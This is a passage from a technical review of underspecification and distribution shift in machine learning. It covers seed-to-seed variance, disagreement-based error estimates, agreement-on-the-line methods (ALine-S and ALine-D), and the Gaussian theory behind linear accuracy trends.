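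Jordan tested whether seeds that score well on some test images also score well on others. The experiment used 60,000 copies of a small ResNet, trained on CIFAR-10 for 64 passes through the data, with an average accuracy of 94.42%. Some pairs of copies differed by more than a percentage point on the test set. Jordan split the test images into two halves and picked the quarter of the copies that did best on the first half. On the second half, these copies were only 0.02 percentage points better than the average of all the runs, so choosing the best-scoring seed would have been almost useless.

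Jordan explains this by looking at single images. If a share ε of the copies misclassify an image, the result on that image varies from copy to copy with variance ε(1 − ε). If errors on different images are also independent, then accuracy over n images has variance

(1/n²) · Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ),

where the sum runs over the images. Jordan illustrates independence with two test images, which 36.2% and 60.7% of the copies classify correctly. Independence predicts that 21.97% of the copies get both right, and the observed share was 21.83%.

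Variance beyond this formula must come from errors that rise and fall together, so some copies really are better than others. Jordan proves that the excess, after a tiny correction for the size of the test set, is an unbiased estimate of the variance in true accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the formula predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points and the measured value was 0.149, which leaves a standard deviation in true accuracy of about 0.03 points.

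This holds for a well-tuned, fully trained network. After only four passes through the data, the true standard deviation was 0.52 points. Doubling the best learning rate hardly changed the measured spread, but it raised the estimated variance in true accuracy about fivefold. A pipeline's settings affect how much its copies differ even without distribution shift.

Jordan then trained 1,000 copies of ResNet-18, a smaller version of ResNet-50, on ImageNet and tested them on four more datasets. The table compares these estimates with D'Amour and colleagues' figures, which still include test-set noise.

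| Test set | 50 ResNet-50s, measured standard deviation (points) | 1,000 ResNet-18s, standard deviation without test-set noise (points) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, original test photographs | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| ImageNet-V2, rebuilt test set | – | 0.07 |
| ObjectNet | 0.2 | 0.18 |
| ImageNet-R, artistic renditions | – | 0.18 |
| ImageNet-Sketch, drawings | – | 0.26 |
| ImageNet-C, brightness | 0.3 | – |
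| ImageNet-C, pixelation | 2.4 | – |

Noise cannot explain the pixelation result. For each image, ε(1 − ε) is at most 1/4, so independent errors can produce a standard deviation of at most 0.22 points across the 50,000 ImageNet test photographs. The observed spread for brightness is close to this limit, so much of it may be noise. Some of the 0.2 points measured on ObjectNet is probably noise too, but Jordan's estimate for a similar network suggests that real differences remain.

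The noise matters more on the horizontal axis, which shows ID accuracy. The measured ID accuracies of Jordan's ResNet-18s had a standard deviation of 0.118 points, nearly the same as for D'Amour and colleagues' networks. Only about 8% of the variance among the ResNet-18s reflected differences in true accuracy. Even if ObjectNet accuracy were an exact function of true ID accuracy, its correlation with measured ID accuracy would be no more than about 0.29. The correlation of 0.22 for the ResNets is therefore not evidence that true ID accuracy predicts ObjectNet accuracy poorly. The protocol's copies are supposed to perform alike in-distribution, and when they do, its check on predictability can hardly succeed.

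Its check on the size of the spread is more informative. With a line of slope 1, a true ID spread of 0.034 points would produce only 0.03 or 0.04 points of OOD spread, but the ObjectNet estimate is about five times that. Runs with nearly identical true ID accuracy therefore do differ in true accuracy under these shifts, though usually by a small amount. On ImageNet-Sketch, Jordan calculates that every 50 runs will on average contain two networks whose true accuracies differ by more than a point. On ImageNet-V2, even the best and worst of 1,000 runs would typically differ by less than half a point. For average accuracy on that mild shift, this is strong evidence against even the weak claim, at least for the models that this one pipeline tends to produce.

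Across the 1,000 copies, ID accuracy explained less than 1% of the variance in accuracy on any other dataset, as expected given the restricted range of ID accuracy. The only notable correlation was between accuracy on ImageNet-R and accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch, with an R-squared of 0.14. Both datasets contain many sketch-like images, so some copies apparently recognise sketches better than others do. Accuracy on sketches was unrelated to accuracy on ObjectNet.

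Jordan first calls the extra variance under shift unexplained, then connects it with a theory by Cohen-Wang and colleagues. In a simple logistic regression without pretraining, they found that runs differ more when the new data contain kinds of input absent from the training data. Training doesn't fit the model's response to such inputs, so the response depends more on the random initial weights. Drawings differ from ordinary ImageNet photographs much more than ImageNet-V2 images do, and the true variance on them is 13 times as large.

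Two later studies report far larger differences. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) adapted a language model to transcribe speech, using six seeds. On held-out recordings from LibriSpeech, a collection of read audiobooks, the percentage of words transcribed wrongly varied by 0.04 points between the best and worst seed. On Common Voice, which volunteers record, it varied by 8.57 points. Part of the increase arises because the Common Voice recordings are harder to transcribe, but relative to the average error rate, the variation was still about four times as large there as on the harder LibriSpeech recordings. With only six runs, a single bad one could produce most of the range on Common Voice, so the study is better evidence that large differences occur than of how often they do.

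*On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* measures how often one can prove that no small change to an input would alter the model's answer, rather than OOD accuracy. Across ten seeds, this rate had a standard deviation of 28.8% and a range of 83%. Jordan found a correlation of only 3.1% between a seed's accuracy on one set of test data and another. For certified robustness, the corresponding correlations were 96.3% and 45.5%, so a large share of the differences between seeds persisted on new inputs. Accuracy-on-the-line doesn't cover this property, but a developer who needs it can't rely on ID accuracy to ensure it.

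### Equally accurate models that new seeds do not find

A small spread between seeds does not show that all near-optimal models are alike. D'Amour and colleagues acknowledge that retraining does not find every such model, because new seeds sample only those that ordinary training tends to reach. *Predicting is not Understanding* describes a way to search for the others.

The method trains several models together, with the same architecture and data, and penalises alignment between their input gradients. A model's input gradient measures how its output responds to a slight change in each pixel. For every pair of models, the penalty is the squared cosine of the angle between their gradients. It is zero when the gradients are perpendicular, which means that the small change with the most effect on one model's output leaves the other's unchanged.

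This penalty alone is too easy to satisfy. An image has so many pixels that each model can respond to a different few, and the models may still give the same answers on every natural image. A second penalty therefore pushes the gradients towards the ways natural images vary. The method learns these from unlabelled images, preferably including some from the shifted distribution.

The first test used collages of four pictures: a handwritten digit, a photographed house number, an item of clothing and a vehicle. In training, all four always indicated the same label. Each of four OOD tests kept one picture informative and randomised the rest. Ordinary training produced models that used only the handwritten digit. Their accuracy was 99.8% when the digit was informative and about 50% (chance) when it was not. Retraining with new seeds would have shown no underspecification here, since every run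 learns the same shortcut.

With both penalties and some further tuning, a set of eight models included one with 90.9% accuracy on the house-number test, one with 81.4% on clothing and one with 67.4% on vehicles. These accuracies are close to those from training directly on each test's own distribution. But not all of these models are examples of underspecification in the strict sense, because direct training on the vehicle pictures gives only 68.6% accuracy, so a model that relies on vehicles alone can't match the digit model on held-out data either. The collages are clearer evidence that ordinary training overlooks usable features than that models with equal ID accuracy can differ greatly.

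A second test, closer to practice, used Camelyon17, a benchmark of tissue images from several hospitals. The task is to detect tumours in images from a hospital absent from the training data. The experiment kept the internal features of a trained network fixed and retrained only the final linear classifier. Changing the seed barely affected accuracy at the new hospital, which was 68.4% with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. When the 12 classifiers in a set had to differ from one another, some were more accurate than that and others less. The best classifier in each set averaged 74.6% with the first penalty and 81.6% with a version of both penalties. Accuracy at the new hospital was not correlated with ID accuracy.

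The experiment used labels from the new hospital to pick the best classifier, so a developer without such labels could not count on the same gain. The plots also mix finished and unfinished models, because they include classifiers from every stage of training. Neither point affects the finding that one set of features supports classifiers with very different accuracy at the new hospital, which was not apparent from varying the seed alone.

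Whether such classifiers count as evidence of underspecification depends on what one wants to know. D'Amour and colleagues define the near-optimal set by what the pipeline could return, and ordinary training may almost never return a classifier that only a special penalty produces. The variation between seeds is the relevant figure for predicting how the next run will behave. But the held-out data do not rule out the other classifiers. Ordinary training does not reach them because of its biases, such as one toward easily learned features, and these biases may lead to the wrong solution every time. All the copies would then agree, with a vertical spread close to zero, and fail in the same way at the new hospital.

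A few labels from the new hospital largely fix this. *Predicting is not Understanding* repeated some of the experiments with 1% of the new hospital's images (fewer than 1,000) set aside. Across models, accuracy on this small sample had a correlation of 0.9987 with accuracy on the new hospital's test images, so it was enough to choose between classifiers that were indistinguishable by ID accuracy.

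## Comparing models' predictions on unlabelled data

A few hundred labelled images from a new hospital can distinguish classifiers with similar ID accuracy, but often no labels are available. A developer can still run two models on the new images and measure the share on which they give the same answer, called their agreement. The remaining share is their disagreement.

Disagreement is direct evidence about underspecification because it shows, image by image, whether two models behave differently, whereas comparing their accuracies shows only the net effect. For neural networks, agreement under shift is often about as predictable as accuracy and often follows nearly the same line.

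### Disagreement as an estimate of error

In *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of networks on the same data with different seeds. The two networks in each pair disagreed on about as many test images as either one got wrong. This doesn't follow from the definitions of error and disagreement. If both networks have an error rate of ε, their disagreement rate can be anything from 0, when they make identical mistakes, to 2ε, when they never err on the same image.

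On three sets of small images, the networks' error was typically between 1 and 1.3 times their disagreement rate. For example, networks trained from different initial weights on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images had an average error of 33.7% and disagreed on 30.7% of the test images.

Jiang and colleagues attribute the near-equality to calibration. Suppose a developer trains many copies of a two-class model and records, for each image, the share q of copies that choose class 0. The copies are calibrated as a group if, among all images with a given q, the share that belongs to class 0 is also q.

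Two randomly chosen copies disagree on an image that has q = 0.8 with probability 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. If the collection is calibrated, 80% of these images belong to class 0, and a random copy gets each one wrong with probability 0.2. The other 20% belong to class 1, and a random copy gets each one wrong with probability 0.8. The error rate is therefore also 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. For any q, both quantities equal 2q(1 − q), so average error and average disagreement match over the whole test set.

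The argument works for any test distribution on which the copies are calibrated, including a shifted one. But calibration fails when the copies share a mistake. If every copy classifies cows on sand as camels, the copies agree on all of those images despite being wrong, so disagreement cannot reveal a shortcut that every copy learns.

In *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, Kirsch and Gal (2022) object that the method is circular, because checking calibration on new data requires labels, and anyone who has labels can measure the error directly. Jiang and colleagues added this caveat to their final version after reading a draft of the criticism.

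Kirsch and Gal found that calibration does not carry over from old data to new, so one cannot avoid the circularity by assuming that it does. They trained 25 networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on CIFAR-10 and CINIC-10. Calibration was worse on CINIC-10, and on both datasets it worsened as Kirsch and Gal added images on which the networks disagreed more. Error still rose almost linearly with disagreement, so the relationship seems real, but calibration does not fully explain it.

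Jiang and colleagues' own test under distribution shift gave mixed results. They used PACS, a benchmark of photographs, art, cartoons and sketches of the same seven classes, and trained networks on one style at a time. For pretrained networks, disagreement roughly matched error except when they were trained on photographs and tested on cartoons or sketches, or trained on sketches and tested on photographs.

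D'Amour and colleagues' retrained networks show how large the mismatch can be. The error rates in the table are 100% minus average accuracy.

| Networks | Test set | Error | Disagreement between two copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 24.1% | 16.0% |
| ResNet-50 | ObjectNet | 74.1% | 50.9% |
| BiT | ImageNet | 13.8% | 6.4% |
| BiT | ObjectNet | 48.0% | 25.3% |

Using disagreement as the error rate would have put the ResNets' accuracy on ObjectNet at 49%, when it was 26%. The estimate was too high because the copies make many of the same mistakes, which don't count as disagreements.

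### A second line, through pairs of models

In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) avoided part of this problem by comparing a pair of models' agreement under shift with the same pair's agreement on ID data, so agreement no longer has to equal accuracy. Each point in their plot is a pair of models, with ID agreement on the horizontal axis and OOD agreement on the vertical, both on the probit scale.

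They tested hundreds of networks on more than 20 shifts, mostly with the collection that Miller and colleagues had trained. It includes 467 networks for CIFAR-10 alone, from AlexNet to modern designs. Three regularities make up agreement-on-the-line:

- Where ID and OOD accuracy have a strong linear relation (R-squared of at least 0.95), so do ID and OOD agreement.
- In those cases, the two lines have almost the same slope and intercept.
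- Where the linear relation for accuracy is weak (R-squared of at most 0.75), the one for agreement is weak too.

Six of the eight shifts in their main comparison show strong linear trends in both accuracy and agreement: CIFAR-10.1, CIFAR-10.2, ImageNet-V2, FMoW-WILDS, and CIFAR-10 with artificial fog or snow. R-squared for these six ranged from 0.974 to 0.999 for accuracy and from 0.974 to 0.997 for agreement.

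The evidence that the slopes match is weaker. Baek and colleagues repeatedly drew ten models at random and compared the two slopes. On every strong shift except CIFAR-10.2, the 95% interval for the difference included zero. But samples of ten give wide intervals, such as −0.072 to 0.061 for ImageNet-V2, and a slope error of 0.05 can change a prediction by more than a percentage point. The test also does not compare the intercepts.

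Accuracy-on-the-line does not imply any of this. Two networks with 88% OOD accuracy agree on only 76% of the images if they never err on the same one, but on all of them if they make identical errors. Models' accuracies could therefore fall on a line while the agreement rates of pairs scatter widely.

The calibration argument does not imply agreement-on-the-line either, since it concerns repeated runs of one procedure. Baek and colleagues also paired networks of different architectures and checkpoints from a single training run. For most of the pairs they examined, agreement did not equal average accuracy on either dataset, yet the pairs still fell on the line. Pairs of poor networks fell on it too, so the pattern was not a by-product of high accuracy.

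The accuracy and agreement lines also seemed to match only for neural networks. On the fog images, random forests, nearest-neighbour classifiers and other older methods lie on the same accuracy line as the networks. Agreement between pairs of these models often follows a line too, but its slope and intercept differ from those of the accuracy line. Random-feature models came close to matching on some shifts, such as CIFAR-10.2. The match therefore depends on how networks err, and not only on the two datasets.

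### From agreement to accuracy

If the lines coincide, unlabelled data are enough to estimate OOD accuracy. The simpler of Baek and colleagues' two methods, ALine-S, has four steps:

1. Measure each model's ID accuracy on labelled held-out data.
2. For every pair of models, measure agreement on the held-out inputs and on the unlabelled OOD inputs.
3. Convert the agreements to the probit scale and fit a straight line, which gives a slope a and an intercept b.
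4. Estimate each model's OOD accuracy as Φ(a · Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + b).

An ID accuracy of 95% is 1.645 on the probit scale. The agreement line for CIFAR-10.1 has a slope of 0.857 and an intercept of −0.205, so the estimated accuracy on CIFAR-10.1 is Φ(0.857 × 1.645 − 0.205) = Φ(1.205), or 88.6%. The accuracy line, which requires labels to fit, has a slope of 0.842 and an intercept of −0.216 and gives 87.9%, so the estimate from unlabelled data is only 0.7 points too high.

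On CIFAR-10.2, the same calculation gives 87.6% from the agreement line and 83.6% from the accuracy line, a difference of 4 points. R-squared is at least 0.996 for both lines, so a nearly perfect fit in agreement does not guarantee that the agreement line matches the accuracy line.

The table repeats the calculation for all six strong shifts and adds the average error that Baek and colleagues report for ALine-S over their whole collection. The starting accuracies are illustrative.

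| Shift | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy from agreement line | OOD accuracy from accuracy line | Average error of ALine-S (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 95% | 88.6% | 87.9% | 1.17 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 95% | 87.6% | 83.6% | 3.93 |
| CIFAR-10, fog | 95% | 88.3% | 87.4% | 1.75 |
| CIFAR-10, snow | 95% | 84.0% | 83.3% | 1.97 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 80% | 70.7% | 68.7% | 2.08 |
| FMoW-WILDS | 60% | 54.8% | 53.1% | 1.44 |

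The agreement line gives the higher figure in all six cases. These overestimates are mostly small, but for a developer deciding whether a model is safe to use, an overestimate is worse than an underestimate.

ALine-S gives the same estimate to any two models with the same ID accuracy, so it cannot detect a vertical spread. The second method, ALine-D, can in principle, because it also uses each model's agreement with the others on the new data.

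For a given pair, let A be the average of the two models' accuracies on the probit scale, and G their agreement on that scale. If accuracy and agreement follow the same line, then A(OOD) = a · A(ID) + b and G(OOD) = a · G(ID) + b. Subtracting one equation from the other removes the intercept:

A(OOD) = G(OOD) + a · (A(ID) − G(ID)).

Once a is known from the agreement line, every term on the right-hand side can be measured without OOD labels. Each pair of models gives one such equation, so n models give n(n − 1)/2 equations in n unknowns, the models' OOD accuracies. ALine-D estimates these accuracies by least squares.

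Solving for the accuracies requires at least three models. Suppose the right-hand side is 1.10 for models 1 and 2, 1.00 for models 1 and 3, and 0.90 for models 2 and 3. The only accuracies with these pairwise averages are 1.20, 1.00 and 0.80 on the probit scale, or 88%, 84% and 79%.

ALine-D had the lowest average error, or tied for it, on seven of the ten datasets in Baek and colleagues' comparison. Its error was 1.11 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.93 on CIFAR-10.2. The strongest competitor was usually average threshold confidence (ATC). ATC sets a confidence threshold so that the share of ID images above it equals ID accuracy, then estimates OOD accuracy as the share of OOD images above the same threshold. ATC did better on ImageNet-V2, with an error of 1.14 points against ALine-D's 2.06. Using two models' OOD agreement directly as the estimate of their accuracy gave an error of 6.70 points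 on ImageNet-V2, so much of ALine-D's accuracy comes from correcting for ID agreement.

The method works with a small collection of models. On ImageNet-V2, sets of three networks gave an average estimation error of about 2.5 points. Checkpoints from a single training run also worked, with an average estimation error of 2.19 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.61 on ImageNet-V2.

### When the agreement line fails, and when it should have

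The two weak cases in Baek and colleagues' main comparison are Camelyon17, with tissue images from a new hospital, and iWildCam, with wildlife photographs from new camera sites. On Camelyon17, R-squared was 0.26 for accuracy and 0.23 for agreement. On iWildCam, R-squared was 0.74 for accuracy and 0.42 for agreement, and the slopes were 0.70 and 0.41. ALine-D's average error was 5.47 points on Camelyon17 and 4.95 points on iWildCam.

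ALine-D did better than ALine-S on both datasets, where ALine-S was off by 8.31 and 6.01 points. Baek and colleagues don't explain why. One plausible reason is that agreement carries some information about which models lie above or below the line, which would make part of the vertical spread detectable without labels.

"Agreement-on-the-Line" treats the parallel failure as useful because a developer can check agreement without labels. A scattered agreement plot warns that ID accuracy may be a poor guide to OOD accuracy, while a tight one suggests that it is reasonable to choose the model with the best ID accuracy. The competing methods also did badly on Camelyon17, but they gave no comparable warning.

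Even if agreement closely follows a line, accuracy may not, because agreement depends only on the models' answers. If the correct labels of all the shifted images in a two-class task were swapped, every pair of models would agree as often as before, but a model with 80% OOD accuracy would now have 20%. Baek and colleagues accept that no method based on unlabelled data can work for every shift without further assumptions.

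Milder changes in the relation between inputs and labels can have a similar effect. *Demystifying Disagreement-on-the-Line in High Dimensions* (Lee, Moniri and colleagues, 2023) works out when disagreement should follow a line for random-feature models, which here are networks whose single hidden layer has random, fixed weights. These models predict a number, so the paper measures disagreement by the average squared difference between two models' outputs.

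Take two such networks with different hidden weights, trained on the same n examples without regularisation (a penalty on large weights). Let N be the number of hidden units. When N is larger than n, and both are large, Lee and colleagues' formula for disagreement can be written as

disagreement = C · n/(N − n),

where C depends on the distribution of the test inputs but not on N. With 1,000 examples, the factor n/(N − n) falls from 0.5 at 3,000 hidden units to about 0.02 at 49,000. Since this factor is the same on ID and OOD inputs, the ratio of OOD to ID disagreement is the same for networks of every width. A plot of one against the other is a straight line through the origin, whose slope is the ratio of the two values of C.

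If only the input distribution shifts, prediction error in this model also follows a line with that slope, but its intercept can differ. Something similar happens on ImageNet-V2 and FMoW-WILDS, where the fitted slopes are close but the agreement line is somewhat too high. The similarity is only suggestive, because the theory concerns squared errors, while Baek and colleagues measure how often models give identical answers, on the probit scale.

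Lee and colleagues prove that disagreement does not follow a line when the two networks have the same hidden weights but different training examples. The line also disappears when there are fewer hidden units than training examples, and it holds only approximately with regularisation.

Lee and colleagues then trained these simple networks on two-class tasks from corrupted CIFAR-10, a corrupted small version of ImageNet, and Camelyon17. Disagreement followed a line on all three, but error did not show a clear linear trend, especially on the last two. They attribute this difference to a change in the relationship between inputs and labels, which does not affect disagreement because it is measured without labels.

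Baek and colleagues' third regularity seems to rule out this false reassurance. On Camelyon17, their deep networks were scattered in both agreement and accuracy, so the scattered agreement correctly indicated scattered accuracy. Lee and colleagues' simple networks lined up in disagreement but not in error, so the same check would have missed the problem. The evidence for this check comes from how certain networks have behaved on certain benchmarks, which is a reason to collect at least a few labels before relying on it.

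### Equal accuracy, different answers

A tight agreement line means that disagreement between networks grows by a predictable amount on the new data, but that amount can be large. So a tight line is not in itself further evidence against underspecification. On CIFAR-10.1, by the fitted line, a pair of networks that agrees on 95% of the original images would agree on 88.6% of the new ones, so their disagreement would more than double, from 5% to 11.4%.

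If accuracy falls under shift and agreement follows the same line, agreement must fall too. If the networks all failed in the same way, their agreement would stay high and would not follow the line. Agreement-on-the-line is therefore evidence that trained networks respond differently to shifted inputs, which is one half of the underspecification claim.

Differences between models' predictions can matter even when they cancel out in average accuracy. If two networks have equal OOD accuracy and disagree on 11.4% of the images, each can be right where the other is wrong on up to 5.7% of all images. A plot of accuracies would show the two networks as a single point, but the choice between them can matter if each fails on a different kind of image.

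In an extreme case, two copies of D'Amour and colleagues' ResNet gave different answers on 51% of the ObjectNet images, while the standard deviation of the copies' accuracies was only 0.2 points. Some of these disagreements must have no effect on accuracy, since both copies are wrong about most images and can choose different wrong classes. Jordan also found on CIFAR-10 that seeds can change many individual answers with hardly any effect on true accuracy. The disagreement rate therefore shows that the seed affects behaviour a lot, but not that some copies are better than others in any respect a user would care about.

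Low disagreement is more conclusive, because two models' accuracies on a set of inputs can't differ by more than their disagreement on that set. If a developer retrains a model ten times and every pair agrees on 99% of the new hospital's images, the developer knows without any labels that the best and worst copies are within one percentage point of each other in accuracy. The same bound holds within any subgroup the developer can pick out, such as images from one scanner. The bound doesn't cover near-optimal models that retraining never produces, and it is far too loose to be useful at the disagreement rates on ObjectNet.

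ALine-D has a related weakness. Suppose that nine models classify cows and camels by the background, a tenth uses the animal's shape, and the usual backgrounds are swapped in the test images. The nine agree with one another and are nearly always wrong. The tenth is nearly always right, but ALine-D would tend to rate it as the worst because it disagrees with all the others. Agreement with the majority can therefore mislead a developer who is trying to find the rare good member of the near-optimal set, which is where developers most need help.

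### Which differences between copies matter

The match between the agreement line and the accuracy line depends on how the models came to differ. Baek and colleagues mostly used networks trained for a long time on the ID data. Many developers now start from a foundation model, a large network trained on broad data, and adjust it only slightly. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) examines whether copies made this way still differ enough for the two lines to match.

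The study varied one source of randomness at a time: the initial weights of the final layer, the order of the training examples, or the random 10% of the examples used to train each copy of the model. In one experiment, the researchers froze CLIP, a network trained on images with their captions, and trained only a final linear classifier on CIFAR-10. They then tested the copies on corrupted images.

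With all three sources, accuracy and agreement on corrupted images each had a strong linear relation with their values on clean images. But the two lines matched only when the final layer started from different random weights. When the copies differed in data order or data subset, the agreement line lay close to the diagonal. These copies were less accurate on corrupted images than on clean ones but agreed almost as often, which means they were making the same mistakes.

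This affects the estimates. The study reports average errors as a percentage of the true score.

| Source of differences | CIFAR-10, corrupted | Reading comprehension, Amazon reviews | Reading comprehension, Reddit | Sentence pairs, SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial weights of final layer | 14.6% | 6.3% | 3.5% | 11.7% |
| Data order | 37.0% | 10.3% | 9.6% | 15.4% |
| Data subset | 35.9% | 16.2% | 13.9% | 15.5% |

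The last three columns are for language models whose weights were all lightly trained. The choice mattered less for these models, and it hardly mattered for a small ResNet trained from scratch for up to 200 passes through CIFAR-10. The ResNet result is consistent with Jordan's finding that one source of randomness produces about as much variation as several.

The amount of underspecification that retraining reveals therefore depends on which arbitrary choices the developer varies. If a developer retrained a lightly fine-tuned model several times and only reshuffled the training data, the copies would agree closely, and the developer might conclude that the pipeline determines the model's behaviour well. Changing the initial weights of the final layer would show that it doesn't.

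The CLIP result also qualifies the idea that matching lines are specific to neural networks, because the classifiers in that experiment were linear, though they used a network's features. Linear classifiers on raw pixels had not shown the effect, so the features seem to matter more than the form of the final classifier.

The study then pooled 11 language models from the GPT, OPT and Llama families. After fine-tuning, the models shared one accuracy line and a closely matching agreement line on reading comprehension and sentence-pair tasks, despite their different pretraining data. ALine-D's average error was 3.6% on both the Reddit and the Amazon questions, compared with 9.2% and 7.3% for the best competing method.

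These results leave out shifts on which the R-squared for agreement was 0.95 or lower. On those shifts, ALine-D's estimates could be very wrong. For CLIP-based classifiers on ImageNet photographs with a glass-like blur, the R-squared was 0.87 and the average error was 74%, against 16% for ATC. On a blurred version of CIFAR-100, the R-squared was 0.93 and the error was 66%. Camelyon17 had the lowest R-squared, 0.59, but an error of only 10%. These errors are relative to true accuracy, so they look worse where accuracy is low, as it is on heavily corrupted images. Even so, R-squared is evidently a crude guide to how far the estimate can be trusted, and even a value as high as 0.93 may not be enough.

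The agreement line also did not hold for models without any fine-tuning. Among pretraining checkpoints of OLMo-7B, an open language model, ID and OOD scores were weakly related for both performance and agreement.

Unlabelled data can be used to adjust models as well as to diagnose a spread between them. Test-time adaptation adjusts a trained model to the inputs it receives in use, without labels. One such method, TENT, changes some of the network's parameters so that its predictions on the new inputs become more confident. *Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line* (2023) reports that adaptation raised R-squared on Camelyon17 from 0.33 to 0.97 for accuracy and from 0.15 to 0.97 for agreement. Models adapted by the same method with different settings also fell on the same line. On ImageNet-V2 and FMoW-WILDS, the linear trends were already strong and stayed strong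 whether adaptation raised or lowered OOD accuracy.

Much of the scatter on Camelyon17 is not a fixed consequence of the shift, because the same networks can be scattered before adaptation and fall close to a line after it. This is consistent with D'Amour and colleagues' claim, which is about what in-distribution data determine, because adaptation also uses unlabelled images from the new hospital.

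## Theory: when a straight line should and should not appear

Networks that fall on a line under one shift can scatter under another, so any explanation of the line has to involve the shift as well as the networks. Researchers have found several simplified settings in which a line must appear. The assumptions behind these results matter as much to the dispute over underspecification as the line itself, because some of them rule it out from the start.

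As Miller and colleagues describe it, an early explanation from Recht and colleagues assigns each image a difficulty and each model a single skill score. Suppose that difficulties are normally distributed with mean m and variance v, and that a model with skill s correctly labels an image of difficulty h with probability Φ(s − h). The model's accuracy is then Φ((s − m)/√(1 + v)). A shift changes m and v, but ID and OOD accuracy are both still linear in s on the probit scale, so plotting one against the other across models gives a straight line.

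The problem with this explanation is that it assumes there is no underspecification. It implies that two models with the same ID accuracy must have the same skill, and therefore the same OOD accuracy. Miller and colleagues also object that it is unclear what the difficulty corresponds to in real data.

### A line from a random shift

Miller and colleagues start from the data instead. Each input x is a list of d numbers, and its label is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Inputs of class +1 scatter around a mean μ and inputs of class −1 around −μ, with independent normal noise of standard deviation σ in every coordinate. A linear classifier has a list of weights θ and predicts the sign of the weighted sum θ·x. The derivation then takes four steps:

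1. For an input of class +1, the weighted sum is normal with mean θ·μ and standard deviation σ‖θ‖, where ‖θ‖ is the length of θ. The classifier is right when the sum is positive, which has probability Φ(θ·μ / σ‖θ‖). Class −1 is the mirror image, so the ID accuracy on the probit scale is θ·μ / σ‖θ‖.
2. The shift replaces the mean μ with αμ + βΔ and the noise level σ with γσ. Here α rescales the old mean, Δ is a random direction of length 1, and β is the distance the mean moves in that direction.
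3. Putting the new values into the formula from step 1 gives Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) = (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + (β/γσ) · (u·Δ), where u is θ rescaled to length 1.
4. The last factor, u·Δ, is the cosine of the angle between the classifier's weights and the random direction. In d dimensions its typical size is 1/√d, because two unrelated directions in a space of many dimensions are nearly perpendicular.

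The points therefore lie near a line through the origin with slope α/γ. With probability at least 1 − δ, a classifier's distance from the line is at most (β/γσ) · √(2 ln(2/δ)/d).

Miller and colleagues simulated this with α = 0.7, β = 0.5, γ = 1, σ of about 0.032 and d = 100,000, which gives a slope of 0.7. An ID accuracy of 90% is 1.28 on the probit scale, so the predicted OOD value is 0.7 × 1.28 = 0.90, or an accuracy of 81.5%. The table shows what happens to that prediction when d is smaller and the other parameters stay the same.

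| Dimensions | Typical distance from the line (probit units) | 95% bound on the distance (probit units) | OOD accuracy the bound allows at 90% ID accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 78% to 85% |
| 10,000 | 0.16 | 0.43 | 68% to 91% |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 1.36 | 32% to 99% |
| 100 | 1.58 | 4.30 | nearly 0% to nearly 100% |

The result covers any linear classifier computed from ID data alone, whatever the training algorithm, seed or number of examples, since none of these carries information about Δ. It also covers many classifiers at once. For 1,000 classifiers in 100,000 dimensions, the bound rises only from 0.14 to 0.23, because it depends only on the logarithm of their number. In the simulation, nearest-neighbour classifiers and random forests followed the same line, although the proof doesn't cover them.

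Unlike the skill model, this one allows underspecification. Two classifiers with equal ID accuracy and directions u₁ and u₂ differ in OOD accuracy by (β/γσ) · (u₁ − u₂)·Δ on the probit scale. If their weights are nearly perpendicular, the typical difference in 100,000 dimensions is 0.07 probit units, or about 2 percentage points near 81.5% accuracy. In 100 dimensions it is more than 2 units. Under the theorem, equally accurate models can still differ from each other, but a random shift in a space of many dimensions will seldom produce a large difference in their OOD accuracy.

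### A shift aimed at one model

The error in step 4 is small only because the shift direction does not depend on the trained model. To show this, Miller and colleagues picked one trained classifier and moved the class mean directly against its weights, using a shift only 3% as long as the random one. By the formula above, this lowers the chosen classifier's OOD accuracy by 0.47 probit units, so a classifier with 90% ID accuracy would fall to 66% instead of 81.5%. The random shift typically changes a classifier's accuracy by 0.05 units.

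D'Amour and colleagues use an aimed shift of this kind in their theoretical case for underspecification. They study random-feature models that predict a number that is a linear function of the input. Two such networks are trained on the same data but have different random hidden weights. When the networks and the training set are large, nearly every draw of the hidden weights gives the same ID error.

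The predictions still differ a great deal. Over a wide range of network sizes with more hidden units than training examples, the average squared difference between two networks' predictions is close to twice the squared error of either one. The difference is this large because the two networks, though equally accurate, make uncorrelated errors.

To exploit this, D'Amour and colleagues approximate one network by a linear function, which gives a direction in the input space that the network responds to. They remove the part of this direction that affects the right answer, leaving a part that changes the network's output but should not. They then add a small constant step in the remaining direction to every test input. In their example with 80 input coordinates, this roughly triples the network's squared error but barely changes the error of an independently drawn network, which has a different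 faulty direction.

This is consistent with the Gaussian theorem because the two results choose the shift at different times. In the theorem, the models are fixed before the shift is drawn at random, so nearly every shift leaves nearly every model close to the line. In the random-feature analysis, the shift is chosen based on one particular model. Each model in a set can have some small shift that would ruin it, even if a random shift almost never does.

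Miller and colleagues judge the experiments similarly. They see "no clear contradiction" with D'Amour and colleagues' results in computer vision, where they call the evidence for underspecification nuanced. For example, the tests for variation between seeds in the skin-condition networks gave p-values of 0.54, 0.42, 0.29 and 0.03, without a correction for running four tests. If there were no real variation and the tests were independent, at least one of the four p-values would fall below 0.05 about 19% of the time.

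The independence assumption can fail in practice, even though nobody designs a new hospital's scanner to defeat a particular network. The theorem also requires a direction that is equally likely to point anywhere in a high-dimensional space. If models tend to classify cows by their background, and backgrounds also tend to change from one country to the next, then u·Δ will be large without anyone intending it.

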